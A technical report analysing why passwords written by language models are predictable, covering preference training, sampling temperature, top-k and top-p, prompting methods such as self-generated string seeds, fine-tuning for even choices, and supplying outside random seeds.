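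The researchers measured how typical an answer was by the probability a base model assigned to it. More probable answers got higher helpfulness ratings with both Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, and the relationship was far too strong to be chance. Raters might still have had good reasons for some of this preference, since an answer can be clearer or better organised without being more correct.

*Verbalized Sampling* then works out what preference training would do with such ratings. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be the base model's probability for an answer $y$, and let the rating be

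$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y),$$

apart from noise. The first term is how good the answer really is, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the raters' taste for the typical. Preference training raises the rating but also holds the model near its starting point, with a strength $\beta$. The model that strikes the best balance has the probabilities

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma} \, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

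If many answers are equally good, the exponential term is the same for all of them and drops out. Only the power $\gamma$ remains, and it is above 1 whenever raters prefer typical answers. Suppose $\alpha$ is three times $\beta$, so that $\gamma$ is 4. If the base model was twice as likely to write one password as another, the trained model is 2⁴, or 16, times as likely to. This is equivalent to lowering the temperature from 1 to a quarter.

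A rater has no reason to prefer one random 16-character password to another, so even a slight preference for familiar-looking strings could decide which one they choose. No one seems to have checked whether raters have this preference when judging passwords, or how often passwords appear in preference data.

The formula can be tested. It raises every probability to the same power, which never changes their order, so the base model's most likely answer should still be the most likely after post-training. West and Potts's result fits this prediction, since 7 was the most common answer both before and after post-training. Ansari's results mostly don't fit, because only three of the 15 pairs kept the same most likely number between 1 and 30. The base version of Gemma 3 4B answered 17 slightly less often than a uniform random choice would, but the assistant nearly always answered 17. In Qwen3-1.7B,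 the base model's most likely answer was 17, but the assistant answered 15 with a probability of 99.3% and almost never answered 17.

The difference between the two kinds of prompt might account for some of these switches, and the formula covers only preference training, not the fine-tuning that normally precedes it. A preference for typical text can't be the whole cause. In Jang and colleagues' tests, Mistral 7B's average error also rose from 0.20 in the base model to 0.45 in the assistant, and the model's public description mentions supervised fine-tuning but no training on human feedback.

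Jang and colleagues point to a simpler cause. Developers usually score one answer at a time, so if a single answer earns the highest score, a model does best by giving it every time. A grader who sees `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w` once has no reason to object to it. The fault appears only when someone compares many answers to the same request, which ordinary grading doesn't involve. The researchers suggest scoring groups of answers instead, but haven't tried it.

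Supervised fine-tuning could also narrow the range of passwords a model writes. Skobelev and colleagues found that a model's outputs become about as varied as the examples it is fine-tuned on, so examples with a few stock passwords would teach a model to write stock passwords. It is not public whether the examples used for Claude, GPT or Gemini contain any.

### Base models are uneven too, and nobody has compared their passwords

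Base models generally do better than assistants at random choice, but they often still do poorly. All three base models that Jang and colleagues paired with assistants failed both uneven five-option tasks. In one case post-training helped, reducing Llama 3.1 8B's error on the 70:30 choice from 0.15 to 0.02. Some base models in Ansari's sample were also far from even. The base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B had a distance of 0.498 from an even choice, nearly as high as the OLMo-2 assistant's.

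Even a small bias matters more in a password than in a single number, because it applies at each character. If a base model chose every character with the slight unevenness that Qwen3-8B's base version showed for digits, a long password would lose only a few percent of its entropy. But a base model's passwords might be much less even than that. People's own passwords are a likely continuation of "my password is", so a good predictor would write something like `P@ssw0rd1`. Such passwords could be more varied than Claude's, but an ordinary cracking program could still guess them early.

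No published test seems to have compared the passwords written by base models with those written by the assistants trained from them. McDaniel's results cover 40 models but don't separate the two kinds. The claim that post-training makes passwords less varied is therefore inferred from tests with numbers, letters and short lists. The inference is reasonable because models show the same habits when writing passwords, but it may not hold, since a number from 1 to 30 takes one or two tokens, while a password takes 16 or more, each of which depends on the ones before it.

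The test wouldn't be hard to run on open models. Llama, Qwen and Gemma assistants repeated passwords in GitGuardian's sample, and their developers have published base versions of many of them. A researcher could give the base model a page of passwords from a real random generator and ask it to continue the list, then give the assistant the same page and ask for one more. Averaging the total negative log-probability of many passwords generated by each model would estimate that model's Shannon entropy. If the base model came close to 98 bits and the assistant didn't, post-training would be the cause. If both fell far short, the cause would lie earlier, in the training text or in how well the model had learned to predict it.

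## Raising the temperature

Raising the temperature flattens a model's probabilities before the sampler draws, which could offset any lopsidedness caused by post-training. On many models, developers can set the temperature in the request. Irregular says this won't make the passwords hard to guess because companies cap the temperature too low, as was true of the Claude model it tested. Removing the cap wouldn't be enough, because a temperature high enough to even out the characters also makes thousands of tokens that don't belong in a password more likely.

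### What temperature does to one character

Temperature divides every score by a number $T$ before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. This has the same effect as the formula that converted GPT-5.2's probabilities to a temperature of 0.7, which raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to one. At $T = 1$ the probabilities don't change. If one character is 100 times as likely as another at $T = 1$, it is 10 times as likely at $T = 2$, because 10 is the square root of 100, and 10,000 times as likely at $T = 0.5$. The ranking of the characters from most to least likely is the same at every temperature.

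In the GPT-5.2 password that Irregular examined, one digit had a probability of 99.7%. Suppose the other 69 characters in Irregular's alphabet share the remaining 0.3% equally. The digit is then about 23,000 times as likely as each of them. At $T = 2$ that ratio falls to its square root, about 151, so the digit's probability becomes 151/(151 + 69), or 69%.

| Temperature | Share of the favourite | Shannon entropy |
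|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 99.996% | 0.001 bits |
| 1 | 99.7% | 0.05 bits |
| 2 | 69% | 2.8 bits |
| 5 | 10% | 6.0 bits |
| 10 | 4% | 6.1 bits |
| An even choice | 1.4% | 6.13 bits |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 helps a lot, but it recovers less than half of the 6.13 bits. At 5, the average unpredictability is nearly at its maximum, although the most likely character is still about seven times as likely as any other.

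### The tokens that don't belong

The table's figures are calculated as if the model could write only the 70 allowed characters. But the sampler chooses from the whole vocabulary, which also contains word fragments, Chinese characters, line breaks and pieces of computer code. Each of these is extremely unlikely in the middle of a password, but there are many of them, and a higher temperature raises their probabilities too.

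Suppose 200,000 such tokens each score 20 points below the favourite character. (Researchers call these points nats, and each one is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.) At $T = 1$, the favourite is 485 million times as likely as any one of them, and all 200,000 together have about 0.04% of the probability. At $T = 2$, the gap shrinks to 10 points, and the favourite is only 22,000 times as likely as each. Since there are 200,000 of them, their combined weight is

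$$200{,}000 \times e^{-10} \approx 9.1$$

times that of the favourite. They take about 90% of the probability.

The problem is much worse for a whole password, which needs 16 good draws in a row. With these numbers, and leaving the other 69 characters out of the sum, more than 99% of 16-character passwords would contain no stray token at $T = 1$, about 1% at $T = 1.5$, and practically none at $T = 2$. Each stray token also becomes part of the model's input for the next character, so one can lead to more.

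A stray token makes the password hard to use, because a login form may reject a Thai letter and a line break may cut the password short, but it doesn't make the password easier to guess. The 20-point gap is only an illustration, and nobody seems to have published the real gaps inside a password.

### Cutting the tail with top-k and top-p

Samplers have two common settings for removing unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p works down the list from the most probable token until the probabilities add up to $p$, and drops the rest. In an example from Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, three tokens have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If top-p is 0.5, the sampler can pick either of the first two but not the third. Firebase lists defaults of 40 for top-k and 0.95 for top-p.

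Both settings work well for prose, but they remove password characters along with the nonsense. Even if the model gave 70 characters the same probability, a top-k of 40 would limit the sampler to 40 of them. A 16-character password would then have at most 85 bits of entropy instead of 98, which is still very strong. In the lopsided example, top-k would keep the most likely character and 39 of the others, and at $T = 2$ the position would have about 1.8 bits of entropy instead of 2.8.

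What top-p removes depends on whether the software applies it before or after the temperature. In Firebase's description, the sampler applies top-k first, then top-p, and uses temperature only for the final choice. In that order, top-p removes every token in the example except the favourite, whose 99.7% probability is above the 0.95 threshold on its own. The sampler then always picks the favourite, whatever the temperature.

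If the software applies temperature first, top-p instead keeps too many tokens. At $T = 2$, with the 69 other characters now included, the stray tokens hold about 86% of the probability. To reach 95%, the sampler has to keep all 70 characters and about 188,000 of the 200,000 stray tokens.

Setting top-k to 70 may not solve the problem, because the 70 most probable tokens are not necessarily the 70 allowed characters. A model that hardly ever uses a zero in passwords may rank it below a stray bracket or a two-letter token.

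### Irregular's runs at three temperatures

Irregular tried three temperatures on Claude Opus 4.6, always with "Please generate a password."

| Temperature | Requests | Times the favourite came back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 18 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 2 |

The favourite was `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w` each time. The formula doesn't work at zero, because it would have to divide by zero, so software treats that setting as an instruction to take the top token at every step. One request at zero therefore gives an attacker an excellent first guess. (It may not be the best one. A less likely first character could lead to a string whose later characters are nearly certain, and that whole string could be more probable.)

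The highest temperature Claude allowed was 1.0. Irregular writes that the passwords at that setting don't seem significantly different from those at 0.7, but ten requests are too few to establish this. The most common password's share was 20% instead of 36%, and the 95% confidence interval for 2 in 10 is about 6% to 51%, which is consistent with either no change or a large drop.

The 50 passwords generated at 0.7 allow a rough prediction of how often the favourite should appear at 1.0. `G` came first in 26 of the 50. All 26 continued with `7$kL9#m`, then 21 had a `Q`, 19 of those a `2`, and 18 of those an `&`. Those 18 passwords were identical. Converting the frequencies at each of these points from 0.7 to 1.0 with the formula gives the favourite an expected share of about 19%. It appeared twice in ten requests, which matches almost exactly, though with so few requests the match is partly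 luck. Raising the temperature probably had the expected effect, but that wasn't enough to make the passwords hard to guess.

The ten passwords at 1.0 follow the same patterns as the others. Five begin with `G`, and none uses a character twice. Nine of the ten are distinct, compared with 30 out of 50 in the larger sample, but smaller samples tend to contain fewer repeats. Four of the ten (the most common password twice and two others once each) are also in the list collected at 0.7, so an attacker with that list could guess them without knowing which temperature the victim used.

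Claude's default temperature is 1.0, the top of the 0.0 to 1.0 range that Anthropic gives, so a program that doesn't set the temperature already uses the maximum. Anthropic recommends values near the top for creative work. Irregular's main result was measured at 0.7, which makes Claude look somewhat worse than it would at its default.

Irregular does not report testing any model at a temperature above 1.0, or testing GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash at more than one temperature. Its argument about those two models depends on the claim that commercial models cap the temperature.

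### Why zero doesn't always repeat

Always picking the most likely token should give the same password every time, and Claude gave the same one ten times out of ten. But Anthropic warns that results won't be fully deterministic even at a temperature of 0.0. Google Cloud's *Experiment with parameter values*, a guide from the time of Gemini 1.5, also says that responses at zero are mostly deterministic, with a little variation.

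Irregular says that companies typically add some randomness at this setting, but the output can vary without it. The rounding differences that Thinking Machines traced to server load can swap two nearly tied tokens. The model then continues from a different character, which changes every later score. *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (Van Koevering and Kleinberg, 2024) lists other possible causes, including how a company spreads requests over its machines and undocumented sampling steps.

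Rounding would rarely change the password Claude generates most often. The top two characters are closest at the first position, where `G` appeared 26 times and `k` 9 times at temperature 0.7. This means `G` scored about 0.7 points higher than `k`, a gap far larger than rounding normally causes. If two characters were nearly tied at one position, the password could come out in two versions, and an attacker would only have to try both.

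### What higher temperatures did in other tests

Since nobody has published a test of passwords at high temperatures, the evidence comes from random numbers, coin flips and survey answers.

Some of the biases are so strong that ordinary temperatures barely affect them. Van Koevering and Kleinberg asked Llama 3 to flip a coin 660 times at temperatures from 0 to 1.0 and got heads every time. At 1.5, 97% of the answers were still heads. They also asked for sequences of 20 flips, which are more like passwords because each flip can depend on the ones before. Llama 3 began 97% of its sequences with heads, tails, heads, heads. At 1.5 it still did so 82% of the time, whereas a fair coin does it once in 16. Most of the models also still switched between heads and tails too often at higher temperatures, about five times in eight flips instead of 3.5. Raising the temperature therefore didn't remove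 the fixed opening or the dependence between neighbouring flips, and Claude's passwords have both faults at 0.7 and 1.0.

Jang and colleagues worked out how much temperature one such case would need. They told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and its score for A was more than 14 points above its score for B. Temperature divides that gap by $T$, and the right gap for a 70:30 split is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 points. The required temperature is therefore

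$$T = \frac{14}{\ln(0.7/0.3)} \approx 17,$$

while OpenAI's interface allowed at most 2. At 2, B would have come up about once in 1,600 answers. In a five-way choice, where the top two options should have had 40% and 30%, the gap was at least 16 points and the required temperature about 56.

These figures don't apply directly to passwords, because a password generator should choose evenly, which requires a gap of ln 1, or zero. No finite temperature shrinks a gap to zero, so raising the temperature can only make the choice nearly even. In the worked example, where the favourite is about 10 points ahead, a temperature of 5 is enough to bring the entropy within 3% of the maximum, if something else keeps the stray tokens out.

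Raising the temperature within the range that OpenAI allowed produced only small measured gains. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 13 survey questions as 100 different people and compared the results with real survey data. The average error, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.490 at a temperature of 0.7 to 0.463 at 1.5. Changing top-p between 0.5 and 1.0 made no consistent difference.

Gu and colleagues had models pick digits that should have been equally likely, and varied one setting at a time: temperature from 0 to 2, top-p from 0.1 to 1, and top-k from 10 to no limit. The answers failed a statistical test for evenness at every setting. When they then raised the temperature in steps to 10, the answers still failed, and the models increasingly wrote text from which no answer could be extracted.

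This is good evidence that high temperatures damage the output, but weaker evidence that the digits stayed badly uneven. Gu and colleagues note that large temperatures brought the results closer to the target. Their main experiments used 1,024 answers, enough for the test to detect quite small biases. In the probabilities they published, the post-trained version of OLMo-3 gave one digit 69%. By the formula, that digit would fall to 40% at $T = 2$ and 15% at $T = 10$, where the choice would have 3.28 of the possible 3.32 bits of entropy. A sample of 1,024 digits chosen at $T = 10$ would still almost certainly fail the test, although the digits would be nearly as hard to guess as perfectly random ones.

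Temperature may also have helped less than the formula predicts because the models in these tests wrote out their reasoning first, and may have settled on a digit along the way. If so, the final token only repeats that digit, and flattening its probabilities is more likely to produce a copying mistake than a fair choice.

Coronado-Blázquez ran the widest comparison, testing six models at six temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0. The effect of temperature varied greatly between models and languages. When asked in Chinese for a number from 1 to 10, GPT-4o-mini always gave the same answer at 0.1 and gave six different answers at 2.0. At a temperature of 2.0, Gemini 2.0 chose 7 in 34% of its answers to the Japanese prompt, 92% of its answers to the Hindi prompt, and all of its answers to the English prompt.

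The other four models, which ran on a local computer, changed little between the lowest and highest settings. At 0.1, the formula raises every probability to the tenth power, so a number twice as likely as another becomes 1,024 times as likely, and nearly all the answers should be the same. Yet Llama 3.1, in Spanish at 0.1, gave the most even set of answers in the whole 1-to-5 test. Coronado-Blázquez suggests that the companies train or run their models differently. Or the setting may never have reached the sampler in the local runs, in which case the results from these four models can't show how temperature affects the answers.

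The temperature at which the text breaks down also varies. At 2.0, GPT-4o-mini added nonsense after the number in roughly 10% to 15% of its answers, while none of the other five models did. Van Koevering and Kleinberg stopped at 1.5 because above that they could no longer find a coin flip in the text. Passwords would probably break down at lower temperatures, because a number or a coin flip takes only one or two tokens, and a stray token has many more chances to appear in a 16-character password.

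### Which models still accept a temperature

Since Irregular's study, companies have been removing the temperature setting. Claude Opus 4.7, released on 16 April 2026 according to AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7*, no longer supports it. On Amazon Bedrock, the service Irregular used, requests that set a temperature fail with the message "temperature is deprecated for this model," according to *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor. OpenRouter (2026), a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores the value instead. LiteLLM, which makes similar software, reports that Claude Fable 5.1 also returns an error for any temperature or top-p other than the default. Anthropic states that models released after Opus 4.6 don't accept top-k either.

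Some older Claude models still have the temperature setting. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) mention requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6 with non-default values as late as November.

Google deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k on 21 July 2026, according to Tech Dev Notes (2026). Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore all three, and Google says later generations will return an error. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* says the model also ignores them.

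OpenAI restricts the temperature setting on its reasoning models. GPT-5 mini accepts only the default of 1, according to an error message that a developer quotes in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 accept other values only with reasoning switched off.

| Model | What a developer can set |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 to 1, with 1 as the default |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Values other than the default still allowed |
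| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Fable 5.1 | The default only |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash | Nothing, because the model ignores the value |
| GPT-5 mini | 1 only |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | Other values only with reasoning off |
| Open models on the user's own computer | Any value |

Irregular's argument about caps is stronger now than when it was published, because nobody outside the companies that make the newer Claude and Gemini models can raise their temperature at all. Nobody outside can lower it either, so an attacker has to collect samples instead of getting the most likely password with a single request at temperature zero. The Gemini models could also mislead a careless tester. Gemini 3.6 Flash, for example, will give much the same results at settings of 0 and 2 because it applies neither.

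### Infinite temperature

With an open model, a user controls the sampler and can raise the temperature $T$ as high as they like. As $T$ grows, $1/T$ approaches zero, and any positive number to the power zero is 1, so all tokens become equally likely. With 70 allowed characters and 200,000 other tokens, the sampler would then pick an allowed character about once in 2,900 draws.

The user therefore also has to block the other tokens by setting their probabilities to zero before each draw. Each of the 70 characters then has a probability of exactly 1/70, whatever came before it, and 16 draws give the full 98 bits. The program has to count the characters because the token that ends the model's answer is also blocked.

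Blocking makes lower temperatures useful too. If all 16 positions were as lopsided as the one in the worked example, a temperature of 5 with the other tokens blocked would give about 96 bits of Shannon entropy. The most likely password would have a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁴. That is far higher than the 1 in 2⁹⁸ of an even draw, but too low for guessing on a login page to work.

So Irregular is wrong that no temperature could fix these passwords. But at infinite temperature the model's scores have no effect on the result. Llama, Qwen, a model with random weights or a short program with no model would pick each of the 70 characters with equal probability. The user supplies the character set and the password's length, and the sampler's random number generator determines each character, so the password is as unpredictable as that generator.

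## Prompting the model to be more random

Most people who ask a chatbot for a password can't change the sampler, but they can change the prompt. Unlike temperature, the prompt can change which characters the model favours. In principle, the right prompt could make all characters equally likely. Irregular concludes that the weakness is "unfixable by prompting or temperature adjustments", but it reports no test of a prompt written to make passwords more random, and nobody else seems to have published one. The available evidence comes from asking models to pick numbers, flip coins and make other small choices. In those tests, one kind of prompt works much better than Irregular's claim would suggest.

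### Asking for randomness and banning the favourite

Telling a model to choose randomly, and explaining why randomness matters, does little to make its choices random. Gu and colleagues told Gemini models to choose one of four servers to inspect, with equal probability, so that an attacker who watched their choices couldn't exploit them. If the choices are even, an attacker succeeds 75% of the time, whichever server they pick. In 1,024 separate calls per model, an attacker who always picked the least inspected server would have succeeded 96.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Zhao and colleagues found something similar when they asked six models to write multiple-choice questions with the correct answers spread evenly over A, B, C and D. GPT-OSS-120B put 54.6% of the correct answers at C and 4.5% at A.

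Banning a model's favourite answer produces a new favourite. When asked for a random number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o picked 42 in 78% of calls. When Jang and colleagues added "Do not pick 42", it picked 37 in 52% of calls. The ban raised the min-entropy from 0.36 to 0.94 bits, compared with 6.6 bits for an even choice among the remaining 99 numbers. Telling Claude not to write `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w` would probably produce another favourite too. An attacker who guesses the wording of the request can find the new favourite by sending the same request a few dozen times.

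Jang and colleagues also tried more elaborate prompts on the five tasks they used to compare base models with assistants. Eight of the prompts, including the plain request, asked for one answer per call. Others named the model's bias, showed it examples, asked it to reason step by step or gave it a sampling algorithm to follow. The average error (total variation distance) was 0.52 with the plain request and 0.43 with the best of the others. The algorithm didn't help much because one step requires a random number, which the model picks with its usual bias.

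Rewording the request at random works somewhat better. For survey questions, Jang and colleagues had a program choose one of 36 combinations of option order, phrasing and layout before each call, which reduced the average error from 0.46 to 0.36. Changing only spaces, punctuation and the opening words had almost no effect. But the program supplies the extra randomness, and choosing among 36 prompts adds at most 5.2 bits. An attacker who knows the prompts can collect the passwords the model produces most often for each one.

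### Why an even list can still be predictable

Two other prompts in the same experiment reduced the error to 0.03. One requested a list of example answers, and the other requested the probabilities. Both let the model describe the distribution without drawing from it. A list of seven As and three Bs matches a 70:30 target exactly, in any order. A model can also correctly write that each of 70 characters should have a probability of 1/70, but something else then has to pick the characters.

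A list of random values can contain each value about equally often and still be easy to predict. When Gu and colleagues asked for 1,024 values in one response, the counts were sometimes close to even, but in some cases the same sequence repeated every ten values, so an attacker who had seen ten values could predict the rest. If such a sequence contains each digit once, the list has at most log₂ 10!, or 21.8 bits, of entropy, compared with about 3,400 bits for 1,024 independent digits.

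When the researchers compared many lists, they found that the first and second values were also biased. An even spread across the whole list doesn't make its first entry harder to guess, so someone who asks for twenty passwords and takes the first one doesn't benefit from it. Choosing among the twenty by rolling a fair twenty-sided die would add at most 4.3 bits of entropy.

Showing the model its earlier answers has a similar effect. With the full history in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose digits fairly evenly but tended to avoid those it had recently given. With only the last answer in the prompt, it tended to switch between 7 and either 1 or 2. An attacker who knows someone's old password could therefore have a better chance of guessing a replacement generated in the same conversation.

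Asking for a longer list doesn't solve the problem either. When Zhao and colleagues had their 11 models write 1,000 values in one response, the best model passed 40% of the statistical tests and the median pass rate was 7%. In a follow-up with two of the models, lists of more than 1,000 values drifted further from the target.

### Having the model make its own seed

The strongest evidence for prompting comes from Misaki and Akiba's *String Seed of Thought* (2025). They prompt the model to write a complex random string first, then calculate its answer from the whole string. The models mostly used one of two methods. The simpler one adds up the characters' numeric codes, divides by the number of options and uses the remainder to select an option. The other, a rolling hash, multiplies each code by a different power of some number before adding, so the order of the characters also affects the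 result.

If the string is the password Claude generates most often, its character codes add up to 1,119. Dividing by 2 leaves a remainder of 1, which could stand for tails. A small change to the string can change the result to heads, so the coin can be nearly fair even if the strings follow obvious patterns.

Misaki and Akiba tested five models, collecting 100 answers at a time and repeating each test ten times. The table shows the average error for a coin that should come up heads 30% of the time, and for a choice from nine options where one should be picked 36% of the time and the others 8% each. The ordinary prompt also asked the model to reason before it answered.

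| Model | Coin, ordinary prompt | Coin, string prompt | Nine options, ordinary prompt | Nine options, string prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.297 | 0.062 | 0.638 | 0.245 |
| GPT-4o | 0.300 | 0.108 | 0.633 | 0.222 |
| o4-mini-high | 0.280 | 0.131 | 0.230 | 0.148 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.296 | 0.045 | 0.609 | 0.109 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.262 | 0.043 | 0.458 | 0.137 |
| Ordinary random generator | 0.040 | | 0.128 | |

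A random generator has some error because 100 draws rarely match the target exactly. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B came about as close to the target as the generator did.

GPT-4o improved a lot with this prompt but hardly at all with Jang and colleagues' algorithm. This is probably because the algorithm depends on a single number, which GPT-4o nearly always picks from the same few, whereas a string gives the sampler dozens of draws and the sum combines them. In a separate test by Misaki and Akiba, the random integers from the model s1.1-32B became more evenly distributed the longer it reasoned.

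The string prompt also made models harder to exploit. Misaki and Akiba had a model play 100 games of rock-paper-scissors against each of ten strong programs that look for patterns in an opponent's moves. With the string prompt, its average score was close to zero, the expected score for a perfectly random player. It scored lower when they only told it to vary its moves.

The method can fail if the model uses only part of the string. QwQ-32B did slightly worse on a fair coin with the string prompt than without it. Of the 1,000 strings the researchers examined, 947 began with a 7. In 50 of its answers, the model decided the coin flip from the first character alone. The string began with a 7 in 45 of those answers, which gave 43 tails and 2 heads.

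Long strings cause a different problem. On the nine-option task, DeepSeek-R1's error fell from 0.446 with strings of 8 characters to 0.141 with about 24, but rose to 0.264 with more than 100. Misaki and Akiba attribute the rise to arithmetic mistakes. The method also works poorly with small models, and Qwen3-1.7B's flips of a fair coin became much more biased.

### What the theorem requires

Misaki and Akiba prove that this method can produce nearly even choices from an uneven string, under certain conditions. In their main theorem, every character in the alphabet must keep at least some minimum probability at each position, whatever came before it. The calculation must be a hash function picked at random from a suitable family, though the same function can serve for every answer. The average distance from an even choice is then at most

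$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{M \cdot 2^{-H_2}},$$

where $M$ is the number of possible results and $H_2$ is the string's collision entropy, the measure based on how often two strings match. The minimum probability ensures that $H_2$ grows with the length of the string.

The limit depends heavily on $M$, the number of possible results. The passwords in Irregular's Claude list have a collision entropy of about 3 bits. With that much entropy, the limit for a coin flip, where $M$ is 2, is about 0.25, so the coin could be far from fair but not completely predictable. For a 16-character password, $M$ is 70¹⁶ and the formula gives about 100 trillion. Since a distance can never exceed 1, the theorem guarantees nothing about the password. To guarantee a distribution within 0.01 of even, the string would need about 110 bits of collision entropy.

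A second theorem covers adding up the characters' codes. It assumes that the characters are independent, and works well if most of them are less than 0.5 from an even choice among the possible remainders. Claude's passwords don't meet this condition for a choice among 70 characters. Their second character is a 7 in 46 of 50 passwords, which puts it more than 0.9 from an even choice.

### A calculation can't make the favourite rarer

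A fixed calculation always gives the same result for the same string. If $S$ is the string and $f$ is the calculation, then

$$\max_y P(f(S)=y) \ge \max_s P(S=s).$$

The most likely result is therefore at least as probable as the most likely string. If one string appears 36% of the time, as Claude's most common password did, whatever the model calculates from it also appears at least 36% of the time, and more often if other strings give the same result. The result has at most 1.47 bits of min-entropy, even if it is a 16-character password that looks nothing like the original string.

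Adding up the codes gives a balanced mix of odd and even totals for the varied passwords in Irregular's Claude list, but it doesn't remove the bias caused by the repeated favourite. A calculation for this reference gives an odd total for 34 of the 50 passwords and an even total for 16. The favourite accounts for 18 of the odd totals, and the other 32 passwords split 16 to 16.

Even with this limit, some string prompts may produce stronger passwords than Claude's. A model may write a more varied string when asked for a seed than when asked for a password, and varying its method of calculation would also add some randomness. In Misaki and Akiba's tests, DeepSeek-R1's strings averaged 45 characters, and no small group of characters dominated them. A password calculated from an entire string like this might be hard to guess. But the researchers checked only single characters and how pairs of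 them were related, so they don't report how often the model repeated an entire string.

Other evidence suggests that the strings can be quite predictable. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) tested the seeds by asking each model for 1,000 random strings of 16 characters, drawn from the 95 printable ones. All the models overused some characters, including `#`, `@` and digits, and hardly used others. The paper proposes comparing two seeds instead of relying on one. If the model wrote both independently and its most common seed appeared 36% of the time, the pair would have 2.9 bits of min-entropy, which is enough to improve a coin flip but far too little for a password.

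A string can also look complex but be predictable. Misaki and Akiba had s1.1-32B write 100 strings in a row at temperature zero, and found that longer reasoning made the strings harder to compress. They describe these as high-entropy strings produced without randomness in the sampler. But an attacker who runs the same model with the same prompts at temperature zero should get essentially the same strings. Compression tests, like password strength meters, can therefore rate a string highly even when an attacker could reproduce it.

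### Combining 68 answers

Combining answers from separate conversations does increase the min-entropy, because the sampler uses new random numbers each time. If someone asked Claude for a password in 68 conversations and joined the answers together, the most likely result would be Claude's most common password repeated 68 times. The probability of that is 0.36⁶⁸, or about 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, so the combined text would have about 100 bits of min-entropy.

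A program could then use a hash function to turn the text into a 16-character password. The 68 answers would have roughly 200 bits of collision entropy, far more than the 110 or so that the theorem requires, so the password would be almost perfectly random. The figure of 68 is only an estimate because it depends on the most common answer's true share. If that share were 50%, the top of the 95% range, each answer would contribute only 1 bit of min-entropy and the method would take 100 conversations. GPT-5.2 would need no more than about 25, since its passwords have at least about 4 bits of min-entropy each.

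The models' passwords therefore contain some of the sampler's randomness, but very little per answer. Asking for all 68 answers in one conversation wouldn't work as well, because they wouldn't be independent.

### Training a model to choose evenly

Training can change probabilities that are hard to change by prompting. In *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three assistants that chose unevenly even when the prompt asked for a random number or a name "chosen completely at random". For numbers from 1 to 10, they set a target probability of one tenth for each number and penalised the model for departing from it. They trained only a small set of added weights, less than 0.1% of the model's size.

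Tuning raised the entropy of Llama 2's chosen number from 1.54 to 3.30 bits, close to the maximum of 3.32. The untuned models would have needed a temperature above 10 to match the tuned ones. If training worked equally well at every character of a 16-character password, the password would have about 97 of a possible 98 bits of Shannon entropy. That is a big assumption, because the model would have to choose evenly among 70 characters each time, whatever it had already written.

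Some of the improvement carried over to requests the models hadn't trained on. After training on the ranges 1 to 10 and 1 to 100, Llama 2 also chose almost evenly among the numbers from 1 to 45. In another test, the models trained on five kinds of task, such as names, dates and occupations, and were tested on a sixth. Their answers became more varied every time, though for fruits and countries the gain was clearly smaller than from training on the task itself. A model trained this way might write better passwords without training on them, but the researchers didn't test passwords.

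Later work has mostly aimed for variety in ordinary writing. Misaki and Akiba cite DARLING and DivPO, two 2025 training methods that reward a model for answers that are both unusual and good. These methods could reduce exact repeats without making passwords random, since GPT-5.2 already writes mostly different passwords that follow the same template. In their 2026 work on survey answers, Skobelev, Fithian and Han came closer to what passwords need by training models to match the variety of a known source. Jang and colleagues propose training models to match whatever distribution the prompt specifies, but haven't tried it.

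### Giving the model a seed from outside

Models handle randomness much better when the prompt supplies it. Gu and colleagues put a random number between 0 and 1 in the prompt and asked for a choice from a list, with each item equally likely. In one example, the number was 0.6394267984578837 and the list had seven colours. Qwen3-32B multiplied the number by 7 to get about 4.48, rounded down to 4 and, counting from zero, correctly chose the fifth colour, purple.

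Qwen3 models with 4 billion or more parameters passed a test for evenness when they converted such numbers into digits, while the two smaller models failed. The four larger models all got the same score, as they would if each had converted every number correctly. So the models that choose unevenly on their own can do the calculation, but they lack an unpredictable number to start from.

Gu and colleagues also gave models the code of a simple random number generator and a seed, and asked them to work out its output without running the code. Qwen3-8B got the correct digit 97.5% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 94.3%, and Qwen3-1.7B 21.3%. When they asked models to choose the seed themselves, the bias came back because the models favoured certain seeds.

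An outside seed protects a password only if the seed is secret and hard to guess. The number in the colour example is the first that Python's standard generator produces from the seed 42, so anyone can reproduce it. That is fine for testing the model's arithmetic, but a password calculated from that number would be easy to guess. A single number with 16 decimal places also has at most 53 bits of entropy, so a full-strength password would need at least two.

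The model also has to use the seed in its calculation. *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts* (2026) reports that adding a random string such as `askfjiwubrc` to the prompt made Gemma 3's answers to requests like "Name 10 Olympic sports" only modestly more varied, raising their average entropy from 3.85 to 4.16. For passwords, the user could tell the model to convert each part of the seed into one character, but would have to check that it had done so instead of producing its usual patterns.

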